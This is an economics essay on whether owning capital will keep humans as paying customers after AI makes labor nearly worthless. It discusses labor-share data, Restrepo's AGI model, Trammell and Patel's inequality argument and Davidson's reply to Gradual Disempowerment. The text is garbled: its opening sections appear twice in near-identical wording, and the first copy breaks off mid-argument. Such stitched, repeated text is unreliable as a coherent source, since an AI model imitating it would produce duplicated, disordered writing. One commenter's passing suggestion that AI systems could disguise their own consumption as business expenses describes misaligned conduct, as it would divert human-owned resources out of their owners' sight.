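# Whether owning capital keeps humans as paying customers after labor loses value

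## The argument that owners can replace wage earners as customers

In a market economy, what firms produce depends largely on what people buy. A bakery that sells out bakes more the next day, while one that cannot cover its rent closes and frees its premises and staff for other uses. Across millions of firms, people with money to spend steer production in this way. Most people earn that money by working. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots come to do nearly all work, wages will dwindle, and most people's influence over what the economy produces would seem to dwindle too. One reply is that humans will still own the machines and the firms, collect the income, and continue to be customers.

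Economists divide total income into the labor share, which is paid for human work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software, land and firms. The reply is, in effect, that the capital share can fund human customers' spending as the labor share does now.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is an influential statement of the worry. It describes how humanity could lose its influence bit by bit, without a sudden seizure of power by AI, and uses a cup of coffee as an example. A customer in a rich city can count on finding one because farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interest, earn money by supplying it. The customer can pay them mainly because he or she does work that someone else wants.

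Two figures support this picture. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and the labor share at around 60%, and they describe the labor share as "remarkably stable" for over a century. Consumer spending was still close to the first figure in the third quarter of 2026, at 67.6% of GDP, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026), although it was less than half of GDP in 1944.

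The second figure needs correcting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) measures the labor share as the percentage of output that goes to workers. In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) reports that the share for nonfarm businesses was 66.2% in late 1960. It was still 63.9% in early 2000. By the second quarter of 2026 it had dropped to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Crosby (2026) in *A new low for American workers*. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, in a speech summarized in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. It reports 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026 and says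 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 below one half.

The labor share has fallen by about eleven percentage points in a quarter of a century, while consumers have kept buying roughly two thirds of output. Either households now spend more of each dollar they earn, or other money (dividends, asset gains, government transfers, borrowing) pays for more of their purchases. There are signs of both. Americans kept up their spending in the summer of 2026 by saving less, and economists cited in Marketplace's *The economy grew 3.4% this summer* (2026) attribute much of the wealth that cushions higher-income spenders to AI-driven stock gains. This is a weak example of owners replacing wage earners as customers, because these households presumably earn salaries too, and a stock gain can vanish faster than a salary.

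### What it means for labor to lose value

The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes labor losing value from wages falling to nothing. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or "compute", into every kind of useful work. The model assumes that, for each task, a finite amount of compute can do what one worker does, though that amount may be huge, as it probably is for a therapist or a nurse. It also assumes that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

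Restrepo then sorts work by whether growth depends on it. Energy, food, logistics and science are likely bottlenecks: the economy cannot keep expanding unless they expand too, or become ruinously expensive. Crafts, live performance and fine dining are likely accessories, since the economy can grow around a fixed amount of them. As compute piles up, machines take on all the bottleneck work. People may still do some of it alongside them, and they may keep some accessory work to themselves. In simplified form, output becomes

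Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything that people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, people and machines multiplied each other's contribution. Now the two simply add up. A worker therefore earns the value of the compute that he or she saves (somewhat less in accessory work, where there are already too many hands), and the labor share is H divided by Q + H.

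If H and Q are both 100, labor gets half of all income. If Q then grows to 9,900 while H stays the same, labor's share falls to 1%, even though no one has taken a pay cut. The gap in Restrepo's long-run figures is far larger. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and there are billions of brains, but long-run estimates for machines go as high as 10^54. Human brains together still far exceed the roughly 10^21 that Restrepo gives for the world's computers in 2025, so the result applies to the long run and doesn't predict when labor's share will become this small.

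Total wages in this model end up higher than before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if human workers need a finite resource that the machines also use, because working in the zone would then take some of that resource away from the machines. When new abilities arrive abruptly, the pay of particular workers can also drop overnight, and so can total wages. The model does show that wages stop growing while output keeps growing, and Restrepo writes that "if tomorrow half the population stopped working, no one would notice."

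### Whether people will go on paying for people

Labor might keep a large share of income if people want things that only humans can supply and there are only so many people to supply them. A concert, for example, may need a human performer, however well a robot plays, because the audience is paying for a human performer.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell takes more seriously than most economists the possibility that labor's share of spending rises as machine-made goods become plentiful. He shows that this can happen even if people could live happily without any human service. In his example, a consumer can get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human-made ones, and each extra unit of either good adds less satisfaction than the last (formally, u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)). If human-made goods stay at one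 unit per head, labor gets about 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods per head, about 52% when there are five, and about 99% when there are ten. Labor's share rises because extra machine-made goods become worth so little that their price falls faster than their quantity grows. Standard growth models tend to leave out this possibility because they treat all goods as a single "output".

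The essay nonetheless argues against it for several reasons. Other things besides labor are scarce, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts and patented products. Military hardware and marketing also keep their value because each buyer wants more than the others have. Human services also take up the buyer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take a human-driven one even if it were free, and a merely good concert has to compete with machine-made entertainment for the buyer's evening.

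The argument about new products seems to me the weightiest of Trammell's, though "seems" is the word.

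## The argument that owners can replace wage earners as customers

In a market economy, what firms produce depends largely on what people buy. A bakery that sells out bakes more the next day, while one that cannot cover its rent closes, freeing its premises and staff for other uses. People with money to spend therefore steer production, and most people get that money from wages. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots come to do nearly all work, wages will dwindle, and most people would seem to lose much of their influence over what the economy makes. One reply is that humans will still own the machines and the firms, collect the income, and remain customers.

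Economists divide total income into the labor share, which is paid for human work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software, land and firms. According to this argument, the capital share can fund human customers' spending as the labor share does now.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is an influential statement of this worry. It describes how humanity could lose its influence gradually, without AI suddenly seizing power. In one of its examples, a customer in a rich city can count on finding a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interest, earn money by supplying it. The customer can pay for the coffee mainly because he or she does work that someone else wants.

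Two figures support this picture. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and the labor share at around 60%, and they describe the labor share as "remarkably stable" for over a century. According to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026), consumer spending was still close to 70% in the third quarter of 2026, at 67.6% of GDP, although it was less than half of GDP in 1944.

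The second figure needs correcting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) measures the labor share as the percentage of output that goes to workers. For nonfarm businesses, that share was 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, in a speech summarized in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). By a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, workers received 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 below 50% (Main Street Independent, 2026, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in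 third quarter*).

The labor share has fallen by about eleven points in 25 years, while consumers have gone on buying roughly two thirds of output. Either households now spend more of each dollar they earn, or other money (dividends, asset gains, government transfers, borrowing) pays for more of their spending. There are signs of both. Americans kept up their spending in the summer of 2026 by saving less, and Marketplace's *The economy grew 3.4% this summer* (2026) cites economists who trace much of the wealth behind higher-income households' spending to AI-driven stock gains. This is a weak present-day example of owners replacing wage earners as customers, because many of these households presumably draw salaries too and a stock gain can disappear faster than a salary.

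### What it means for labor to lose value

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes labor losing value from wages falling to nothing. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or "compute", into every kind of useful work. He assumes that for each task, a finite amount of compute can do what one worker does, though that amount may be huge, as it probably is for a therapist. He also assumes that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

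Restrepo then sorts work by whether growth depends on it. Energy, food, logistics and science are likely bottlenecks: the economy cannot keep expanding unless they expand too, or become ruinously expensive. Crafts, live performance and fine dining are likely accessories, since the economy can grow around a fixed amount of them. As compute piles up, machines take on all the bottleneck work. People may still do some of it alongside them, and they may keep some accessory work to themselves. In simplified form, output becomes

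Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything that people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and machines now simply add to each other's output, where before AGI they could multiply it. A worker therefore earns the value of the compute that he or she saves (somewhat less in accessory work, where there are already too many hands), and the labor share is H divided by Q + H.

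If H and Q are both 100, labor gets half of all income. If Q then grows to 9,900, labor gets 1%, even though no one's pay has fallen. Restrepo's own figures are far more lopsided. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and there are billions of brains, but long-run estimates for machines go as high as 10^54. By this measure, people are still well ahead of today's computers, which Restrepo puts at 10^21 in total. The result therefore applies to the long run and doesn't predict when the economy will get there.

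Total wages in this model end up higher than before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if human workers need a finite resource that the machines also use, because the zone would then take some of that resource from the machines. When new abilities arrive abruptly, the pay of particular workers can also drop overnight, and total wages can fall for a time. Restrepo writes that in the long run, "If tomorrow half the population stopped working, no one would notice," because wages level off while output keeps growing.

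### Whether people will go on paying for people

Labor might still keep a large share of income if people want things that only humans can provide, because the number of humans is limited. A concert, for example, may need a human performer, however well a robot plays, because the audience is paying to see a person perform.

Philip Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) shows that labor could receive most spending even if consumers could live happily without any human service. In its example, a consumer can get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human-made ones, and each extra unit of either good adds less satisfaction than the last (formally, u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)). If human-made goods stay at one unit per head, labor gets about 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods per head, about 52% when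 there are five, and about 99% when there are ten. As machine-made goods become plentiful, an extra unit is worth so little that their price falls faster than their quantity grows. Standard growth models tend to miss this possibility because they lump all goods together as "output".

Trammell nonetheless argues against it. Natural beaches, historical artifacts and patented products are scarce, just as labor is, and military hardware and marketing keep their value because each buyer wants more than the others have. Human services also take up the buyer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take a human-driven one even if it were free, and a merely good concert by human performers has to compete for the buyer's evening with whatever entertainment machines can provide.

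New products probably matter most. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that songs would one day make up nearly the whole economy, since people can use only so many horses and yurts. That prediction would have failed because people invented cars and telephones. Original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now because rivals kept introducing other drinks. Inventive machines would presumably add new products even faster. Trammell grants that football and chess may be exceptions and describes the case as a set of arguments of varying rigor. Trammell concludes that a taste for human-made things will probably slow the fall of the labor share without reversing it. Even if that is wrong, if most of the remaining labor share goes to a few star entertainers, nearly everyone else will have little wage income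 to spend.

### Davidson's case for the owners

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a falling labor share would cause a structural decline in household purchasing power unless there were redistribution on an unprecedented scale. Tom Davidson, who writes on how AI could concentrate power, disputes that this follows in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he labels "very rough".

The argument starts from the division of income between those who work and those who own capital. If AI systems do the work and nobody pays them, labor's share is zero and all income goes to the owners, who are human. These owners need no talent for investing, since AI can invest for them, provided it is not working against them. Competition would not obviously displace them either, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profit. If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects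 the ease of copying them to push those wages toward their running costs, with taxation as a further safeguard.

Davidson claims that humans as a group would keep their spending power, but says that only a small fraction of them would own the capital and expects economic power to become much more concentrated.

Jan Kulveit replied just as roughly in the comments. Kulveit understood the position to be that everyone owns index funds, which hold shares in every company on a list, and that states tax AI. Kulveit objected that such funds may miss the new wealth when technology remakes the economy, and that property rights and taxes last only while a state enforces them. An institution can also collect income in a person's name and leave that person almost no say over it. In the thirteenth century, the forerunners of Britain's tax office collected customs for kings who had a great deal of say over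 the money. The office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king has almost no say over what it collects.

The royal example shows that title and control can separate, but it is weak evidence that they would do so unnoticed. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their powers through open conflict, in which one king was executed and another deposed.

On the state, Davidson answered that everything already depends on it, so moving from wages to capital income would not increase that dependence. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that a worker who loses their savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The same co-author noted that the law bars most Americans and Canadians from investing in several leading AI companies while these remain private. But another commenter observed that such rules restrict AI systems at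 least as much, so they shift wealth from some humans to others. In much of the exchange, Davidson is defending the human share as a whole, while several of the objections concern how many humans would have any part of it.

### The links in the chain

The ownership argument multiplies several fractions together. If wages have fallen to nothing, then

human consumers' share of output = capital share × human-owned fraction × fraction of that income reaching its owners × fraction of it they spend on consumption

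The human-owned fraction is the part of all capital whose income legally belongs to humans, directly or through funds and firms. The values below are illustrative.

| Link | Value | Part of output remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 1.0 | 100% |
| Human-owned fraction | 0.9 | 90% |
| Fraction reaching the owners | 0.8 | 72% |
| Fraction spent on consumption | 0.3 | 21.6% |

In this example, humans own 90% of everything but buy little more than a fifth of what the economy makes, compared with about two thirds in the United States now. This is mainly because the owners spend so little of their income. If they spent 90% of it, they would buy 64.8% of output, close to the present US figure. Rich people generally save more of their income than poor people, so the number of owners affects how much humans buy, as well as fairness.

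The formula does not include control, meaning the ability to decide what a firm or asset does. An owner may receive every dividend while someone else decides what the company builds. This lack of control matters little for the 21.6%, which owners spend as they please, but it matters a lot for the rest.

Of every 100 units of output, the owners receive 72, of which they spend 21.6 and save 50.4. Another 18 belong to them but do not reach them, because firms retain the money or it goes to fees and taxes. The remaining 10 do not belong to humans. Most of what people save pays for investment, such as power stations, chip factories and data centers. Investment is also spending, and it influences what gets produced just as shopping does. Some savers, such as a couple preparing for retirement, are also postponing purchases. Low consumption therefore does not by itself mean that humans have lost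 their influence.

The argument depends on whose purchases the investment eventually serves. A chip factory may exist to help make medicines for humans in twenty years, or to make chips for more chip factories. Davidson argues that if humans control all the disposable income, the economy will build chips only to the extent that they are useful to humans. That holds if owners, or agents faithful to them, direct the investment toward something the owners eventually want. One commenter raised the possibility that AI systems could blur the line between their own consumption and business expenses, so that money counted as human investment would serve other ends. Human owners could also invest without aiming at consumption. Forethought's essay points out that some rich people compete over the size of their fortunes, and that two people doing so could in principle drive the capital share to one.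 Their investment would never turn into anyone's consumption.

### Share and level

Human income can grow even as the human share of total income shrinks. Suppose output rises from 100 to 10,000 while the human share of income falls from 100% to 5%. Human income then rises from 100 to 500. With output up a hundredfold, humans as a group end up poorer only if their share drops below 1%. Dilution means that an owner's fraction of the whole falls because new capital belongs to others, and the owner may still grow richer as this happens.

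Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, humans keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but play a shrinking part in economic decisions, until most activity may serve purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. The example above is a case of relative disempowerment, since humans live five times better on average but someone else controls the other 95% of income. How bad that is depends on whether one values being a customer for the good life it provides or for the say it gives in what civilization does with its resources.

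The fivefold rise in income is an average, and a person who owns nothing gets none of it. Purchasing power also depends on prices, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. If human income rises fivefold and the price of land rises tenfold, people can afford half as much land as before, even if entertainment has become much cheaper. Restrepo makes the same exception for wages when people and machines both need a finite resource. Owning some other kind of capital does not guarantee protection, because a family with shares in a software company still has to buy food from someone who has land.

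## Trammell and Patel's fully automated economy and who owns it

Davidson's reply assumes that a small number of humans will own the capital. Trammell and Patel make a similar assumption in *Capital in the 22nd Century* and follow it through several generations. (Philip Trammell is the economist who doubts that a taste for human-made goods will preserve labor's share of income, and Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster.) In their economy, humans keep owning every robot, data center and company, and AI advisers invest for them. Trammell and Patel still conclude that, without a steep tax on capital or unprecedented generosity from the rich, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are wealthiest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs.

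Trammell and Patel call an economy fully automated when every good has a machine-made version or a close substitute, and machines are plentiful. People may go on working, even for high pay, but production doesn't need them. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when this will happen.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Many economists rejected this as an account of history. Trammell and Patel agree with those critics, but they think Piketty's argument will hold in the future.

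### Complements and substitutes

The dispute is about how the return on capital changes as people accumulate more of it. A carpenter gets much more use out of the first hammer than the third. If the rich keep buying hammers while the number of carpenters stays the same, each hammer earns less, and carpenters can charge more because their labor is now scarce relative to hammers.

Trammell and Patel's other example is a desert where a small group owns all the oases. An owner who digs one more oasis earns more and barely lowers the price of water. But if all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, the price falls by a larger factor than the supply grows, so together they earn less than before, and the gains go to everyone else who uses water.

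Economists call capital and labor gross complements when adding capital lowers capital's share of income, as in the desert. They are gross substitutes when adding capital raises that share. The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 1. This elasticity, written σ, measures how strongly firms switch between machines and workers when relative prices change. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2. For a constant σ,

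capital income ÷ labor income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and the amount of capital per worker grows a hundredfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and capital ends up with less than 1% of income. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half and capital ends up with 87%.

Trammell and Patel give several reasons for thinking that σ has been below 1. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result to be very robust for the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, even though capital has grown enormously. Inventors have concentrated on saving labor, which makes sense if labor is scarce. Finally, the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries, whereas each improvement in technology could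 have permanently raised the growth rate if adding machines without more workers had remained useful.

A rich person who saved more therefore raised other people's wages and reduced the returns of other rich people. As the rich accumulated capital, workers had more to spend as customers.

Full automation ends this correction because machines no longer need workers to run them, so the thousandth robot can be about as useful as the first. Restrepo's formula is the extreme case. It adds the output of compute to the output of people, so σ is infinite and each new unit of compute produces as much as the last. Trammell and Patel need only a σ above 1 and capital that keeps accumulating for capital's share of income to climb toward 100%.

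Capital's share has already been rising. Trammell and Patel mention a recent figure of 44% for US nonfarm businesses, and the labor share of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 leaves about 47% for everything else. That is above the historical range, but it does not show that σ has passed 1, since capital's share can also change for other reasons, such as a shift in what people buy.

### Who owns American capital

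If all income is going to come from capital, it matters a great deal who has the capital at the start. Trammell and Patel describe the US distribution with Gini coefficients. A Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. (To calculate it, take the average gap between two people picked at random and divide it by twice the average holding.)

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that owned all the capital in the world, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75 once wages stopped mattering. The highest income coefficient recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

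Actual wealth comes in many forms, and the poor hold the less promising ones. Real estate, usually a home, makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own. A cheap house in Kansas City plays no part in making chips, robots or electricity, and it isn't a luxury that the very rich will compete for. Most of its value comes from an aging building and from being near other people. The land itself is worth little. For about $411,000, the price of the median US house, a buyer could get over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The owners of the house still avoid paying rent, but they can't use it to pay for food or medicine unless someone with an income wants to live there.

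Firms stand to gain much more from automation, and far fewer people own their shares. Trammell and Patel infer from each wealth group's 2023 holdings that the Gini coefficient for publicly traded stock is well over 0.9. The table shows those holdings beside Federal Reserve figures for the first quarter of 2026.

| Households, by wealth | Trammell and Patel, 2023 | Federal Reserve, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
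| Top 1% | 54% | 50% |
| Next 9% | 39% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 6% | 11.6% |
| Bottom half | 1% | 1.1% |

The newer figures for the next 40% and the bottom half are from the Federal Reserve's series *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The top two rows follow from The Motley Fool's *How many Americans own stock?*, which draws on the same accounts.

The upper middle class thus owns about twice as large a share as Trammell and Patel believed. A recent gain doesn't explain the difference. In the 2026 series, the next 40% already held 12.1% at the end of 2023, and in an earlier edition, the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2024), the top 1% held 49.4% on the same date. Coverage doesn't explain it either. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* include privately held corporations in corporate equities, and the owners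 of those are typically richer still, so the official figures should look more concentrated than Trammell and Patel's. The Federal Reserve announced an error correction to the accounts in March 2024, and the older numbers may predate it.

The official figures also have a weakness, because they depend on a survey that takes place only every three years. Federal Reserve staff use the survey to divide national totals among households and forecast the division for later quarters, according to the *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. The figures for early 2026 came out before the results of the 2025 survey, so they presumably rest on the 2022 survey.

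The correction makes little difference. If every household within a group held the same amount, the newer shares would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the older ones. The true figure is higher because holdings within each group are also unequal. According to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), the richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion in early 2026, nearly half of the top 1%'s total. The average household in the top 1% owns roughly 2,300 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half.

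Share ownership became more concentrated after the dot-com crash. The next 40%'s share of equities fell from 21.2% in the third quarter of 2002 to 11.0% in 2019, while the top 1%'s share rose from 39.3% in 2001 to 52.4% in 2019. The division has hardly changed since then, even during the AI boom.

Shares have become worth more compared with everything else. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025. The rich hold more of their wealth in stocks, while middle-income households, as CBS News notes, tend to have theirs in their homes. A stock boom therefore widens the wealth gap even if nobody sells any shares. The top 1% held 31.7% of all US wealth in the third quarter of 2025, and Bloomberg's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly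 to three years of stock gains. This is a mild version of what Trammell and Patel expect to happen to the house in Kansas City.

The equity holdings of the next 9% rose from $20.6 trillion in the first quarter of 2026 to $24.0 trillion in the second, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). That increase is almost six times what the bottom half of the country owned in stocks, which The Motley Fool puts at about $590 billion.

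Few families could live on their shares. The Motley Fool reports that 58% of adults owned some stock in April 2026, down from 62% a year earlier, and that the median family with stock held $52,000 of it in 2022. Even a 10% return on that amount would be $5,200 a year.

### Why the gaps would widen

Unequal ownership at the start does not have to make inequality keep growing. If everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, all fortunes would grow at the same pace. Trammell and Patel think income inequality would then settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. But they expect it to keep rising, because the rich will probably save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns.

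If someone lives entirely on capital, their wealth grows each year at a rate equal to their return multiplied by the fraction of income they save. Suppose two people reinvest everything, one at a return of 20% and the other at 15%. After 20 years, the first fortune is 38 times its original size and the second is 16 times, so the ratio between them has grown by a factor of 2.3. If the first person started with ten times as much as the second, they now have 23 times as much, although both are far richer than they were.

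Differences in saving can matter even more. If two owners both earn 20% a year on their capital, but one saves 90% of that income and the other saves 50%, their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year, and the ratio between them grows about fourfold in 20 years. In a fully automated economy, the rich can all save at the higher rate without pushing down the return on capital, which they could not do in the past.

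Large fortunes earn higher returns partly because good investing has fixed costs. Piketty found that the largest US university endowments earned the highest returns from 1980 to 2010, which he attributed to their ability to hire better managers and access more kinds of investment. Wealthy investors also benefit from access to private companies, which ordinary savers mostly can't buy into. These companies' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel expect that share to keep growing if more of a firm's value lies in secret technology that small investors cannot assess. A company also has less reason to sell shares to the public if the public has hardly any money. They concede that AI could instead reduce the advantage of large fortunes by making good advice cheap or by pooling small savings.

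At present, new founders keep overtaking families with inherited wealth. That source of turnover would disappear once software does the work of entrepreneurs, because the software's owners would pass it on to their children.

Wages also let each generation build wealth of its own. Young people save part of their pay, live on the savings in old age, and leave behind capital that makes the next generation's work more productive. Without wages, what a child eventually owns depends on the parents' wealth per child and on how much of it they pass on. A family that spends its fortune could almost never recover. Trammell and Patel expect families to respond by setting up trusts that stop descendants from spending the money quickly, and expect such trusts to own more and more. Charitable foundations could also grow. US law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but a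 foundation that earns 20% and spends 5% still grows by about 15%.

Even if people all have the same AI advice, how much wealth they end up with also depends on how much risk they take. Suppose an investment gains 60% or loses 50% with equal probability. Its average return is 5%, but after one win and one loss, someone who puts in everything each time turns $100 into $80, while someone who puts in a sixth of their wealth each time ends up with about $101. A sixth is the fraction given by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth and therefore long-run growth. Trammell and Patel point out that, if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, those who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost surely end up with nearly all the wealth.

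The same logic applies to countries. For 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had underused workers who became much more productive with imported machines and methods. If machines don't need workers, a large labor force no longer attracts investment, and countries' incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital they began with. Oil or sunshine may help some poor countries, but natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the developing world's share (about half in South Africa).

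### What happens to customers

Americans' spending is already concentrated, though nobody knows exactly how much. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics estimated that the top tenth of earners accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025 (Bloomberg, *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending*, 2025). Moody's later changed its method to take account of taxes, and its figure for all of 2025 is 45.8%, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The bottom 60% of households account for 23% of spending.

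Moody's estimates these purchases rather than observing them. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Moody's calculates each income group's savings and treats the remaining outlays as spending, so an error in estimating the savings of the rich also distorts the estimate of their spending. Beacon Economics, a consultancy, says a related Moody's claim, that the top fifth accounts for nearly 60% of outlays, is almost certainly wrong in both level and trend.

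Another method is to ask people what they buy, as the government's Consumer Expenditure Surveys do, but these surveys seem to miss many affluent households. The Dallas Fed found that the top fifth received about 47% of income in that sample and 60% in the Federal Reserve's survey, and concluded that the expenditure surveys may understate how concentrated consumption is. The top tenth's share could be well below 46%, but the surveys that would support a lower figure have a known bias toward understating it.

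The newest wealth survey also shows mixed results. Rugaber (2026), in *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, reports that median net worth among the richest tenth of families rose 31% between 2022 and 2025, to $3.6 million, while the youngest families lost ground. Income inequality still fell slightly, because incomes rose broadly.

Wages are the main reason that spending is so much less concentrated than stock ownership. The top tenth by wealth holds 87% of equities, while the top tenth by income does perhaps 46% of the buying. A simple example gives an idea of what would happen without wages. Suppose the economy produces 100 units of income, all of it goes to capital, and households receive it in proportion to the stocks they own now. If the top tenth spends 30% of its income and everyone else spends 90%, then:

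| | Income | Spent on consumption | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 87 | 26.1 | 60.9 |
| Everyone else | 13 | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| Total | 100 | 37.8 | 62.2 |

The top tenth now does 69% of consumer spending and supplies 98% of the savings. A builder choosing between a thousand plain apartments and a private resort will consider who can pay, and so will firms deciding which medicines to develop or which towns to serve. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beach but taking no interest in Kansas City.

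In Trammell and Patel's economy, wealth concentrates among the people who spend the smallest share of their income, so the owners become worse customers over time. An owner who earns 20% a year on their wealth and spends 2% of it consumes a tenth of their income. If such people owned nearly everything, consumption would take roughly 10% of output, compared with about two thirds in the United States today. The rest would go into building more capital, for purposes that a small number of patient people had chosen or their ancestors had written into a trust. Humans would still direct the economy, but mostly as investors, and most humans would have no part in directing it.

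Even so, the bottom half would not necessarily become poor. If the economy grew to a hundred times its current size, 1.1% of it would give them an average income about 2.2 times today's average for the whole population. But many people in the bottom half own no stock at all, and the 1.1% would shrink if the rich kept saving more and earning more. Everyone else's living standards would then depend increasingly on gifts or on the redistribution that Trammell and Patel recommend.

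Narrow ownership could also hold down total consumption before wages disappear. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that differ in skill and wealth and that save partly as insurance against losing their skills. Firms automate and earn extra profits, called rents, on work that they no longer pay people to do. Only a fraction θ of these rents goes to the country's households, whose return on savings is

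R = r + θ × (rents ÷ capital)

where r is the ordinary return on capital. The remainder leaves the household sector altogether.

Automation leaves both consumption and capital lower than they would otherwise be in the pessimistic version, and higher in the optimistic version, where ownership is broader. The two versions also differ in other ways. In the pessimistic one, low-skilled workers lose most of their paid tasks, fewer people move up to skilled work, and automation makes older capital obsolete. Bayraktar presents the pessimistic version as a stress test and finds that reversing its assumption about skills alone raises consumption substantially. A rough comparison with US data puts the present economy near the boundary between the two versions.

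### Doubts about the endpoint

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100%. Albrecht describes two ways labor's share could fall to zero. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, so that σ is infinite and human work is worthless. Or workers could keep earning something while capital grows without limit, so that their pay becomes a negligible share of income.

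The second route requires that adding machines stay worthwhile for investors, however many machines already exist. Their return must compensate them for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, and for the value their machines lose. AI hardware loses value quickly because better models replace it, and Albrecht considers 30% a year plausible. At that rate, new capital would have to earn more than 33% a year forever. If the return ever fell below that, for example because land or energy ran short, accumulation would stop, with capital's share at perhaps 70% or 80%. Albrecht complains that Trammell and Patel skip this middle case.

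Restrepo's model casts doubt on the first route as Albrecht describes it. In the model, machines are perfect substitutes for people, yet wages don't fall to zero. Labor's share of income disappears only because compute keeps growing, so both routes depend on growth in capital.

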